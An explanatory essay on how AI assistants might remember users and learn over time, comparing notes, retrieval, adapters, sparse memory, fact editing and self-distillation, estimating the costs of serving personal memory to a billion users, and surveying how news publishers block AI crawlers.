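The first is that a context window helps a model locate an answer it already has, rather than teaching it anything new. During training, the model learns to solve many kinds of problems. Examples in the window then show it which of these problems it is facing, even when some of the examples are wrong. If training covered nothing similar, more examples won't help. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* makes a similar point about Bayesian reasoning, which can only choose among the hypotheses it starts with.

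The second claim is that retrieval misses what the assistant doesn't know to ask for, such as the guest's shellfish allergy. The third is that corrections don't last. Spending an hour correcting a model doesn't change its weights, so users learn not to bother. They can add instructions, but these take up space in the context window and may have side effects.

The second claim has the most support. In the test with four years of mail and photos, memory searches missed most of the records needed for hard questions. The third is too strong as a description of current products. They do store corrections, although Google lists ignored corrections among Gemini's known errors. Gwern's evidence for the first is mainly that chatbots can't write like him even with 100,000 tokens of his prose in the context window. But he also blames this on the training that gives chatbots their standard personality,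 so it's a poor test of what the window can do.

### The case for notes and new models

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in his reply to Patel, *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, that continual learning in Patel's sense doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. He calls it a "nerd snipe", a puzzle so attractive that it distracts researchers from more useful work. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him as saying that scaling up existing systems will produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that models would transform the economy even without continual learning. That could be true even if they never became good personal assistants.

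*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, explains how this might work. After each task, the model writes a few short notes that always stay in its context window, and longer documentation that it can open when needed. In the essay's example, which uses made-up numbers, the window holds a million tokens, half of them reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half is full after 50 days. By then the company has released a better model, which condenses the notes and carries on.

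Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 84 days apart. At 10,000 tokens a day, the space would run out before the new model arrived, but at 6,000 it would just about last. This shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since few jobs produce even 6,000 tokens of essential new facts a day. Writing good notes and knowing when to ignore them is a more serious problem. The essay reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored.

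The essay suggests training models to write and use notes. One copy of the model does a task and writes notes, and a fresh copy attempts other tasks with those notes. The reward is based on how well both copies do, with a penalty for long notes. About 89% of the later tasks would be similar to the first, and 10% would be unrelated so that the model also learns when its notes don't apply.

The PraxisMemBench results support this approach. Training a system to keep better notes roughly doubled its success rate, and perfect memory removed most of the remaining failures, all with fixed weights. But the tasks were in apps, with steps that are fairly easy to write down, so the results don't show whether notes could replace an editor's six months of experience.

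### Why training on new material destroys old abilities

An alternative to notes is to keep training the model while it works. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network is trained on new material. This can happen because different skills share the same weights. If training on a user's messages changes weights that the model also needs for arithmetic, its arithmetic may get worse, and nothing in those messages will correct it.

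Researchers measure forgetting by testing a model on older material before and after new training. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. When they updated all the weights, the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89%.

An overall score can hide forgetting, because new correct answers offset lost ones. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers question by question. Acquisition is the share of questions that go from wrong to right after training, and forgetting is the share that go from right to wrong. When OLMo2-7B was trained on newer web pages, acquisition on true-or-false questions about recent news was 25.3% and forgetting was 13.1%, so accuracy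 rose by 12.2 points. Some of these changes must be lucky or unlucky guesses, since random guessing gets about half of such questions right. But if the same thing happened with facts about a user, an assistant could improve on average and still forget something important, such as a shellfish allergy.

A third method is to teach several skills in sequence and retest all the earlier ones after each step. This is closest to how an assistant is used in practice, and it can reveal damage that builds up slowly.

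How much a model forgets depends heavily on what it trains on. Öncel and colleagues trained six models on broad collections of web pages and found almost no loss of general ability. Each model's average score on thirteen tests changed by no more than one percentage point. Many of the pages were new copies of old ones, so the models were also training again on material they had already learned. Researchers do this deliberately by mixing old training data with the new, which they call replay. Gwern considers forgetting largely solved by large models and a small amount of replay, perhaps 5% extra data. However, Transformer reports some evidence that larger models forget more, and Lin and colleagues object that the amount of material to replay keeps growing as the model gains experience. Personal data is narrow and scarce, like the stream of single facts that Lin and colleagues used, so an assistant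 that trained on it would be at greater risk of forgetting than the models in Öncel's study.

### Five ways to store what the model learns

The main proposals differ in what they change and what they learn from. The last one does not change the weights while the assistant is in use.

| Method | What changes | What it learns from | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic evaluation | Some or all of the weights | The next token in the user's text | It picks up style but few facts |
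| Adapter | A small set of added weights | Example answers | It has limited room and can still harm other abilities |
| Sparse memory | A few hundred slots in a memory layer | New facts in many wordings | The model needs a special layer |
| Fact editing | A small part of the existing weights | One statement | It can harm unrelated abilities |
| Learned latent memory | A store of vectors outside the model | Success on practice tasks | People can't read the memories |

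**Dynamic evaluation** trains the model on text as it arrives. The model reads a passage and predicts each token, and software calculates the loss L, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then changes the weights W slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss:

W ← W − η∇L

Here ∇L is how the loss changes with each weight, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

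*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested dynamic evaluation on current open models. The software updated part of the last quarter of the network after every 128 tokens and reset it for each new document. On 20 long books, a small model that could see only the last 2,000 tokens had a loss of 3.093. Extending the window to 32,000 tokens lowered the loss only to 3.091. Dynamic evaluation with the short window lowered it to 2.922, meaning the model gave the correct next token about 19% more probability on average (the geometric mean). On models with a newer design called linear attention, the gain was under 1%, apparently because they already make a similar adjustment as they read.

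But this training taught the models a book's vocabulary and style, not its contents. On a test of finding facts planted in a 16,000-token text, a model with four billion weights scored 81% with the whole text in its window and 18% with only the last 2,000 tokens. After training on the whole text, it still scored 18% with the short window. Saka's method is deliberately simple, and other researchers have reported better retrieval from models that they trained in advance to use such updates. An assistant trained with the simple method might match a user's writing style better, but it would not learn facts such as who is coming to dinner.

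**Adapters** leave the original weights in place and add a small correction. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B and A are much thinner matrices. With W of size 4,096 × 4,096, B might be 4,096 × 16 and A 16 × 4,096. The number 16 is the rank. Training then changes 131,072 weights instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. A company could keep one shared model and give each user a separate adapter, though storing and serving a billion adapters has its own costs.

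The low rank limits how much the adapter can learn. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can improve the recipes but would hardly turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Adapters also don't prevent forgetting, because the correction affects everything the model does. In the trivia experiment, training an adapter still reduced the NaturalQuestions score by 71%.

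**Sparse memory** tries to avoid this damage by changing only weights that the model rarely uses for anything else. Lin and colleagues replaced one layer of their model with a memory of a million slots. For each token, the layer looks up 32 slots in each of four parallel searches, so any one fact involves only a tiny part of the memory. To choose which slots to update, they borrowed a formula from document search. Its score for slot i is

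(c(i) / Σc) × log((N + 1) / (n(i) + 1))

The first part is the slot's share of all lookups while the model reads the new fact. In the second part, N is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n(i) is how many of those batches use the slot. If all 1,000 use it, the logarithm is zero, so the slot won't change however often the model looks it up while reading the new fact. Training updated the 500 slots with the highest scores. The model learned at least as many facts as with the other methods, and its NaturalQuestions score fell by only 11%.

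This needs a model with a memory layer, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to models that have already been trained, and again finds much less forgetting than when training updates every weight. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) instead trains the model to select where in its weights to store new information.

**Fact editing** is the most direct method. Programs such as ROME and MEMIT change a few middle layers so that the model completes one statement differently, for instance with a friend's new address. According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), such edits often make the model worse at unrelated things. Further edits add to the damage, which is a problem for an assistant that might need several a day for years.

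**Learned latent memory** stores the vectors that a model computes while reading a text instead of the text itself. *ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives each passage from the user's history one vector for finding it and a series of vectors that hold its content. When a request arrives, the model selects some passages and chooses how much of each to load, possibly nothing. It learns to do this by trial and error, with a reward whenever its final answer is right, so it can learn that the passage most similar to the request isn't always the most useful. On four tests of personal memory, this improved accuracy by about 25% relative to the best competing method, but the models were small, with three and seven billion weights.

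This training happens before anyone uses the assistant. Afterwards, new memories go into the store and the weights stay fixed. The user can't read or correct a vector as they could a note, and a new model would probably need a new set of vectors. Google's Titans, which Transformer describes, goes further by adding a small memory network that changes its own weights whenever it reads something surprising, while the main model stays fixed. A later Google design, Nested Learning, has some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. These Google models had at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the models probably just forget a little less.

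### The same knowledge in the weights and in the window

For a fact that a user states once, Saka's results mostly favour showing it to the model when needed over simple training on the text. He trained a model with 27 billion weights on 100 facts, going over each one 20 times. When he asked reworded questions in the same plain layout as the training text, the trained model answered 78% correctly, compared with 53% when the fact was in the prompt instead. When he put the questions in the format of an ordinary chat, accuracy with the fact in the prompt rose to 80%, but the trained model's fell to 30%, because training had mostly taught it to complete a particular pattern of text.

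Training on 30 facts also lowered a smaller model's score on school mathematics problems from 86.5% to 48.5%. Most of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, but 14 of the 38 points came from worse reasoning. In another experiment, Saka trained a model on a statement of a rule for sorting groups of three numbers. The model could recite the rule perfectly, but it sorted new examples no better than chance.

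Gwern acknowledges that training a model on a fact generally works less well than putting the fact in its context window. He thinks this is because training creates only a few routes to the fact, so a question in unfamiliar wording may not reach it. Training on many paraphrases of the fact, or on questions and answers about it, helps.

Self-distillation is a more promising method. The model first answers with some extra information in its window, such as an article or a worked example, and training then teaches the same model to answer that way without it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the question x and writes its own answer y. The teacher also sees the extra information c. Training reduces the difference between them, which in theory is

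D = E[log(π(y|x) / π(y|x, c))]

where π is the probability of the answer and E is the average over the student's answers. (In practice, a related measure worked better.) Because the student practises on its own answers, it moves less far from its original behaviour than it would by copying an expert word for word.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model hadn't seen in its original training. The model got 80% of test questions right after ordinary training on questions and answers, and 89% after self-distillation. With its weights unchanged and the correct article in its context window, it got 91%. The self-distillation score is the strongest of these results for storing facts in weights.

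The 91% accuracy depends on a search that always finds the right article. If a real search finds it in a fraction q of cases, and the model fails whenever the search does, accuracy is 0.91q. To match the 89% from self-distillation, the search must succeed about 98% of the time. Personal memory searches fall far short of that on hard questions, so training the knowledge into the weights could still work better when the assistant doesn't know what to look for. But this experiment used about 200,000 tokens of articles and generated roughly five times as much training text from them, whereas a personal fact such as a friend's allergy might appear only in one sentence of a complaint about a restaurant.

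Self-distillation also works for behaviour. Saka had the model judge examples with the rule in its prompt, then trained an adapter to make the same judgements without the prompt, rather than training on the statement of the rule. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two models scored 0.83 and 0.88 after this training, compared with 0.84 and 0.88 when they could read the rule. Their ability to follow other instructions hardly changed. When Saka used an answer key instead of the model's own judgements and quadrupled the learning rate, the adapter learned the rule almost perfectly, but the model became much worse at following a different rule.

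The evidence on long sequences of training is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a closely related form of self-distillation to teach a model mathematics, science, the use of software tools and programming, in that order. By the end, the model scored 10% on tool use, down from 49% before any training. When the teacher changed quickly along with the student, the model collapsed after the third subject. With a more established method, which rewards whole answers instead of correcting every token, the model learned more slowly but ended above its starting level in every subject. An assistant that works for one person for months would need a much longer sequence of training than these four subjects, so self-distillation isn't yet safe to run unattended.

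For news, retraining is a weaker alternative to search. Öncel and colleagues trained models on more than a year of web pages published after the models' cutoffs, and their average score on questions about that period rose by about four points out of 100. Search added far more on LiveNewsBench, though the results aren't directly comparable because Öncel and colleagues used mostly educational pages and true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. Better training data can help with facts that have changed. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), further training that kept each person's records in date order raised a model's accuracy on current facts from 42% to 98%, though part of that gain may come from seeing the records at all, rather than from their order.

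### Which levels depend on learning in the weights?

The model itself doesn't need to learn current facts, because looking them up is faster and more accurate. The developer can supply newer background knowledge with the next model.

Recalling facts about a user doesn't require the model itself to learn either, at least when somebody has stated those facts. A note can hold the friend's exact address, and the user can change or delete it. An address in the weights may survive an edit or come back in a different wording, and Gwern himself mentions how hard it is to make a model unlearn something. Training might help an assistant recognise that it should check for allergies when booking dinner, but a company could train that general knowledge into one model for everyone and keep each user's allergies in a file.

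The same is largely true of judgement. How much an assistant flatters its user seems to depend heavily on the developer's training, which doesn't require separate weights for each user. ElasticMem also learned to choose memories by training on practice tasks before anyone used it. A personal adapter could still help with matters of taste, such as how a user likes a letter to sound, because people often recognise what they want without being able to describe it.

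The answer matters for learning on the job. Even there, good notes may be enough for procedures, since an assistant that remembers whom to phone and which report format the firm uses would need fewer corrections than a fresh copy. The difficult part of the test is the tasks its notes don't cover. The company Engram, co-founded by Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory, is betting that these tasks require changing the model's weights. *Memory and Continual Learning*, a page by the investor Sequoia Capital, describes Engram's aim as a model that knows a company as well as an employee of several years does. Nobody has yet shown whether Engram is right, because none of the experiments above compared good notes with good notes plus training in an assistant that received months of feedback from one person.

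Training after release would also make an assistant harder to check. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warns that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps changing. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, raises the same problem for methods that make models behave as intended, many of which assume a single fixed model. A company with a billion personal adapters would have to find a way to test them all.

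One of Saka's experiments shows how far weight training is from learning like an employee. The model had to pick the correct statement of a court's ruling, and its accuracy started at 69.0%. Training on its own judgements lowered this to 65.5%. Self-distillation can teach a model to do unaided what it can do with extra information, but here a few worked examples in the prompt hadn't helped either, so there was nothing useful to transfer. Training an adapter on correct answers from outside raised accuracy to 74.5% with 256 answers and 77.5% with 1,024. A user who corrected an assistant five times a day would need about seven weeks to supply the smaller set and nearly seven months to supply the larger one. A person's corrections usually include reasons, so they contain more information than multiple-choice answers, but the assistant would also need a way to learn from those reasons.

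## What would it cost to do this for a billion people?

To remember its users, a company has to store information about each of them and have a model read it when they ask a question. The figures below are illustrative. They assume 1.2 billion users, about as many as used ChatGPT each week in September 2026, who each ask five questions a day. They are based on the prices developers pay, which presumably include some profit, so a company that runs its own model may well spend less.

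### Storing what the assistant knows

Text takes up very little space. At about four bytes a token, a 2,000-token profile is 8 kilobytes, so profiles for a billion people would take up about 8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Even a million tokens of old chats and mail is only 4 megabytes per user.

A personal adapter, the set of extra weights described earlier, is much larger. A rank-r adapter for an m × n weight matrix has r(m + n) weights. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, has seven large matrices in each of its 80 layers. A rank-16 adapter for all of them has 207 million weights, or 0.41 gigabytes at two bytes each.

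The KV cache is larger still. It consists of the intermediate results a model keeps for every token it has read, so that it need not read the token again. In each layer, these are a key, which determines how much later tokens draw on this one, and a value, which is what they draw. Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, give the size per token for standard models as

2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

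The 2 stands for keys and values, and the KV heads are parallel sets of them within a layer. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers and 8 KV heads of size 128, and uses two bytes per number, which makes 327,680 bytes a token. (Llama's own window holds only 128,000 tokens, so the million-token figure shows what a model of its shape would need.)

| Stored for each user | Per user | 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
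| 2,000-token profile, as text | 8 KB | 10 terabytes |
| A million tokens, as text | 4 MB | 4,800 terabytes |
| Rank-16 adapter | 0.41 GB | 0.5 exabytes |
| KV cache for a million tokens | 328 GB | 393 exabytes |

An exabyte is a million terabytes. If hard drives cost $20 a terabyte, the drives to store one copy of every adapter would cost about $10 million, and the drives for one copy of every KV cache about $8 billion. A very large company could afford either. But a hard drive that reads 250 megabytes a second would take 22 minutes to load one user's cache, so the company would need much faster and more expensive storage.

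### Reading it for every question

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, regardless of prompt length. Including a million-token history with a question therefore costs $4, while including 10,000 tokens selected by context packing costs 4 cents. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same input price for GPT-6 Luna.

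At five questions a day, the personal text alone would cost this much per user per year:

| Read with each question | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000-token profile | $0.37 | $14.60 |
| 10,000 packed tokens | $1.83 | $73 |
| Million-token history | over the 100,000-token limit for this price | $7,300 |

For 1.2 billion people, the full history would cost $8.8 trillion a year with Opus 5.5. Packed text would cost $88 billion with Opus and $2.2 billion with Haiku. Writing the answers would add about one cent per 500 tokens with Opus 5.5. Prices have been falling. The older Opus 4.1 costs $15 per million input tokens, nearly four times as much as Opus 5.5.

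Developers get a discount when a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, because the model can reuse the KV cache for that part. With Opus 5.5, reading a million tokens costs $4, or 20 cents if they are cached. Reading them and saving the cache costs $5 if the cache lasts five minutes and $8 if it lasts an hour. Ten questions about the same million tokens within an hour would cost $9.80 with caching instead of $40. But someone who asks one question in the morning and another in the evening would pay at least $10 with caching instead of $8, because the cache expires in between.

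OpenAI also sells caches that last at least 12 hours. For GPT-6.1 Sol, storing a million tokens this way costs $5 and each later reading costs 10 cents, while reading them without a cache costs $2 each time. Caching starts to save money at the third question, and five questions over a working day cost $5.40 instead of $10. Google charges $0.50 an hour to keep a million tokens cached for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which comes to $4,380 a year, and the rate doubles in January 2027.

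The discount covers only the part of the prompt before the first change, so a new date in the first line is enough to lose it. Context packing selects different emails for each question, so only the standard instructions and perhaps the profile can stay the same. Packing is still cheaper, because 10,000 fresh tokens cost 4 cents and a million cached tokens cost 20 cents.

Providing current information adds the cost of web searches. Anthropic and OpenAI charge $10 per 1,000 searches, and Google charges $14 after a free allowance. Reading the results costs extra. An average web page has about 2,500 tokens, so reading one with Opus 5.5 costs about as much as the search. At the 6% search rate that Amani and colleagues found for ChatGPT, a user would need about 110 searches a year, or $1.10 in search fees. Watching for events costs more. The week of hourly checks on the train strike would cost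 $3.36 with Opus 5.5 if each check required one search and one page.

### Waiting for the answer

A model has to read the whole prompt before it writes the first word. For a standard model with P weights, L layers and a width of d numbers per token, reading N tokens takes roughly this many operations:

2PN + 2LdN²

The 2PN term is the work of passing each token through the weights, and the rest is the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. For a model like Llama-3.3-70B, with a width of 8,192, a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations. A prompt of a million tokens is 100 times as long but takes about 950 times as many operations. If eight GPUs, the chips that run most large models, each performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would process the short prompt in 0.4 seconds and the long one in six minutes.

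Newer designs avoid most of the comparisons. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that compares each token only with selected earlier ones. Lengthening its context from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the computation needed to write each new token by about a quarter.

Personal questions also take longer because the assistant has to search the user's records, sometimes in several rounds. For example, it can't look for restaurants near the user's hotel until it has found out which hotel that is. Google's system separates general questions from personal ones so that it can answer the general ones faster, as Venkatachary explains. For personal questions, users may see a "Personalizing" message while Gemini retrieves and reasons over their data, and those using its slower models can press "Answer now" for a faster response.

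If a general answer took two seconds and a personal one ten, and one question in five was personal, the average wait would be 3.6 seconds, compared with ten if every question were treated as personal. But the software has to sort the questions before it has looked at the user's records. "Find a restaurant for Thursday" may look general, and the software could then answer without checking the records and miss a guest's allergy.

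### OpenAI's fivefold saving

A profile shortens what the model has to read for each question, but a background process has to write the profile and keep it up to date, even for users who may never ask a question that depends on it. Since nobody is waiting for the result, the company can run this work when its computers are less busy. Anthropic charges developers half price for work that can wait. At that rate, reading 10,000 tokens of new chats per user per day would cost $219 million a year for 1.2 billion people with Haiku 5.5, and $8.8 billion with Opus 5.5. The cost also depends heavily on how often the process rereads old chats.

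OpenAI reports that it cut the computing needed to provide dreaming, its background memory process, to free users to about a fifth of what it was. At that ratio, capacity for 100 million people could serve 500 million. OpenAI says the reduction made it practical to extend the new memory system to free users and to give Plus and Pro subscribers more memory. It doesn't explain how it achieved the reduction. A smaller model or less frequent updates would need less computing, but either could make the profiles worse.

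### Smaller caches and stored caches

DeepSeek has reduced several of the factors that determine the size of the KV cache. Its recent models merge neighbouring tokens into shared entries. The newest also shares entries between several layers and stores the main part of the cache in four bits per number instead of sixteen. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, needs 7% of the cache memory of the earlier V3.2 at a million tokens. V4.1-Flash needs about a quarter as much as V4-Flash, or 890 bytes a token.

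At that size, a million tokens take 0.9 gigabytes instead of 328, and caches for everyone take 1.1 exabytes instead of 393. These are DeepSeek's own figures, and they leave out a small separate cache for the most recent tokens. DeepSeek found only a marginal loss of quality from four-bit storage, but this doesn't show how well the model would find a guest's allergy among a million tokens of someone's chats. Other companies would have to train new models to get the same saving.

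With KV-LTM, Kfir and Kfir propose keeping caches for months or years instead of hours. After each conversation, the assistant saves the text and its KV cache. When the user later asks a question, the assistant loads the saved conversations one at a time, adds the question to each and writes a short answer, then combines the answers. The model doesn't have to process the old text again, and it can use each full conversation instead of a summary.

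Kfir and Kfir assume 30,000 tokens per user per day, or about 11 million a year. For all but one of the models they examine, a year of caches takes between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes per user, compared with 49 megabytes for the text. Storing these caches for 1.2 billion people would take at least 400 exabytes. It would take about 12 exabytes if the caches were as small as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's.

Loading is also slow. A year of caches for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, would take nearly five minutes to load at an assumed five gigabytes a second. An assistant could load only the conversations that seem relevant, but then it could again miss the one that matters. The caches also stop working when the company changes the model, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days. Rebuilding them by reprocessing a year of text would cost $44 per user at Opus 5.5's price.

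Kfir and Kfir haven't built the system, so these are estimates, and nobody knows whether it answers questions better. Their case for keeping the original text is stronger. They cite an experiment in which a system answered 67.4% of questions correctly when it searched the original chats and 45.4% when it searched facts extracted from them. Keeping the text costs very little, so a company has little financial reason to delete it after writing a profile.

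Commercial services keep caches for much shorter periods. Microsoft's *prompt caching* describes a service that, when GPU memory is full, moves keys and values to storage attached to the same machine and can keep them there for up to 24 hours.

### Serving many adapters at once

A GPU works most efficiently when it handles many users together, because it can load the shared weights from memory once and apply them to everyone's tokens. Adapters preserve much of this advantage. For user u, each adapted layer computes

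Wx + Bᵤ(Aᵤx)

where x is the layer's input and only Bᵤ and Aᵤ differ between users. If each user had a complete model of their own, the GPU would have to load a different W for every user.

The adapters still need space in GPU memory, where they take room from the KV cache. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) calculates that 100 gigabytes can hold between 16 and 474 adapters of rank 64, depending on the model. With a billion users, an adapter will rarely be in GPU memory when its owner asks a question. Loading a 0.41-gigabyte adapter from a drive that reads five gigabytes a second takes only 0.08 seconds. But a GPU that answered eight different users every second would have to load 3.3 gigabytes of adapters a second, two thirds of what the drive can deliver.

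One remedy is to load adapters before anyone needs them. *MinT* (2026) describes a server with four GPUs that used 64 different adapters in one batch and kept hundreds more in ordinary memory. When new adapters were loaded in advance, the server answered 95% of requests in under ten seconds, down from 24. But the preparation took nearly seven minutes, and the software would have to predict which users were about to send a request.

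Smaller adapters also help. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) presents a way to train adapters that need up to 16 times less memory. With a model of three billion weights, this let a server do up to 51% more work when loading adapters was the bottleneck. *Scute* (2026) uses adapters of a few megabytes and served 1,024 customers from one graphics card. At eight requests a second, 82% of requests got a first token within a second and the rest of the answer at an acceptable speed. With standard software, which needed the same adapters in a larger form, 9% did.

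At five megabytes each, adapters for everyone would take up 6,000 terabytes, little more than storing a million tokens of text for each user. The card in that test has 48 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a leading model, so the results may not carry over to the best assistants. A very small adapter can also store less about its user than a larger one.

Training the adapters adds to the cost. OpenAI charges existing customers $5 per million tokens to train GPT-4.1 mini and $25 to train GPT-4.1. At those rates, one pass over a million tokens for each of 1.2 billion users would cost between $6 billion and $30 billion. OpenAI would probably have to repeat the training for each new model, since an adapter fits only the weights it was trained with. It has closed its training service to new customers, so it evidently isn't preparing to sell personal weights that way.

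### The supply of memory

Even a company with enough money has to get enough memory chips. If 1.2 billion people each ask five questions a day, about 69,000 questions arrive every second on average. If each takes ten seconds to answer, the company is answering nearly 700,000 at once and needs GPU memory for all of them.

Nvidia's B300, one of the largest GPUs, has 288 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 141 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If the company also keeps 10% of the memory free, 118 gigabytes are left, enough for 36 users with 10,000 packed tokens each. The company would need about 19,000 of these GPUs to hold everyone's text, and more at busy times. With a million tokens per user, it would need at least 790,000, even if their memory held only KV caches.

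The memory in these GPUs comes from the same few manufacturers as the memory in phones and laptops. It uses about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory of the same capacity. Demand from AI data centres led to a shortage in late 2025. That December, Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers. It said it expected tight supply to last beyond 2026. New factories take years to build, so designs that need less memory per user are valuable even to a company that could afford more memory.

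Running the model on the user's own device would spare the company most of these costs. At four bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes. If it is built like Llama-3.1-8B, the KV cache for 10,000 tokens takes another 1.3 gigabytes. This fits on a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory, although the phone's other apps need memory too. However, small models make more mistakes with personal records, as Mei and colleagues found in a test with four years of mail and photos. The device could instead do the searching and packing, and send only the selected text to a larger model. That would save the company some work, but it would still have to pay to run the large model. It also requires phones with plenty of memory, which a shortage makes more expensive.

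### Who can afford which design

A company can now afford to give everyone, including free users, a text profile, a searchable history and a small model that reads a few thousand selected tokens. At list prices, reading the personal text costs about $2 per user per year and searches cost another dollar, not counting the answers and background updates. With a leading model, reading that text alone costs $73 a year. A $20-a-month subscription can cover that, but it is a lot to spend on a free user.

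Agents that work for long periods cost more because they read and write throughout a task. In Anthropic's example, an hour of programming with Opus 5.5 costs 58 cents without caching, or $212 a year at one hour a day. That would use up most of a $20 monthly subscription, which may help explain why OpenAI first offered its dots only on expensive plans.

Reading a million-token history for every question makes sense only for valuable work. A lawyer might pay $4 to have a model read an entire case file, but few people would pay that to reschedule a dinner. Caches cost less per person when many people use the same text. If 1,000 employees share a million-token company handbook, keeping it cached all year for Gemini 3.7 Flash costs $4.38 per employee, plus a few cents for each reading. A firm can also spread the cost of an adapter by training it on company procedures and sharing it among its staff.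 Stored caches like those in KV-LTM are more realistic for someone with a powerful computer at home. Kfir and Kfir estimate that 512 gigabytes would hold four to 18 months of conversations, depending on the model.

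## Can an assistant be given the access it needs safely and lawfully?

A company that can afford the storage and the searches still needs permission to read the information. To move the dinner, an assistant may need an article about the strike, messages from the guests, and a calendar on a phone that runs another company's software. The user can grant some of this access, but can't consent for the newspaper, the guests or the phone's maker. The more an assistant can read and do, the more damage someone can cause by misleading it.

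### How much of the news is closed to assistants?

Publishers use a public file, robots.txt, to state which crawlers they want to keep out. OpenAI has three crawlers that publishers can admit or refuse separately. GPTBot collects training data, OAI-SearchBot supplies ChatGPT's search, and ChatGPT-User opens a page when that is needed to answer someone's question. A publisher that refuses only GPTBot still lets ChatGPT use its pages to answer questions about the day's events.

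Three recent counts show how much the answer depends on the sample. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, covers about 500 publishers worldwide as of November 2026. *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, from FT Strategies, a consultancy that advises publishers, covers 70 large publishers in July. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports a January count of the biggest British and American news sites.

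| Count | Refuse GPTBot | Refuse OAI-SearchBot | Refuse ChatGPT-User |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPTC, about 500 publishers | 38% | 20% | 25% |
| FT Strategies, 70 large publishers | 56% | 23% | not given |
| Tobitt, 50 biggest sites | not given | not given | 52% |

Tobitt also reports that 71% of nearly 100 sites block crawlers that fetch pages for live answers. This higher figure covers four crawlers from three companies, so it doesn't show how many sites are closed to any one assistant. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of publishers are closed to ChatGPT, and about half of the very largest are.

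These are published requests, and crawlers can ignore them. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from a company that sells web-scraping tools, found that 64% of newspapers restrict AI crawlers by name but only 8% use anti-bot software. Some publishers also make typos in the file. In January Anthony Katsur, who heads the advertising industry's technical standards body, urged publishers to block anyway, arguing that it is never too late because assistants have to keep coming back for fresh articles. That gives publishers more bargaining power over current news than over an archive that developers have already copied.

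Publishers have other reasons to block crawlers. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026), 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for training, up from 22% in spring 2025. Another 36% came from crawlers that mix training, search and other purposes, which a publisher can't admit for search alone. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it benefits from publishers' worries. A newer signal lets publishers set separate permissions for search, training and use in AI answers, but IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* found it on only 21 of 502 sites.

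Google is in a stronger position than its rivals. Publishers can block Google-Extended, which covers Gemini's training and its use of their pages in answers, and 33 of the 70 in the FT Strategies sample do. But this doesn't keep their articles out of the AI summaries in Google Search. To keep them out, they would have to block Googlebot, the crawler for ordinary search, and all 70 leave at least part of their site open to it.

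### Paying for news, or going to court over it

An assistant may have a publisher's articles even if the publisher refuses its crawler in robots.txt, because a contract can provide them through a private feed. El País refuses Perplexity's crawler, although the newspaper's owner, PRISA Media, has a partnership with the AI search company. USA Today refuses Meta's crawlers despite a reported deal. FT Strategies counted 48 publicly known relationships between publishers and technology companies, 30 of them for AI or AI search.

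The terms of licensing deals matter as much as the number of deals. A training licence may cover a fixed set of articles, while a licence for live answers may charge each time an answer uses an article. Contracts can also cover only certain titles, countries or products, so a licence to use a publisher's news in a chatbot may not extend to an agent that checks for strikes overnight.

The cost estimates above assume about 110 searches per user a year. If an assistant opened three articles per search at one cent each, the articles would cost $3.30 per user a year, or about $4 billion for 1.2 billion people. A subscription could easily cover that, but for a free user served by a small model, it would more than double the estimated cost of reading and searching.

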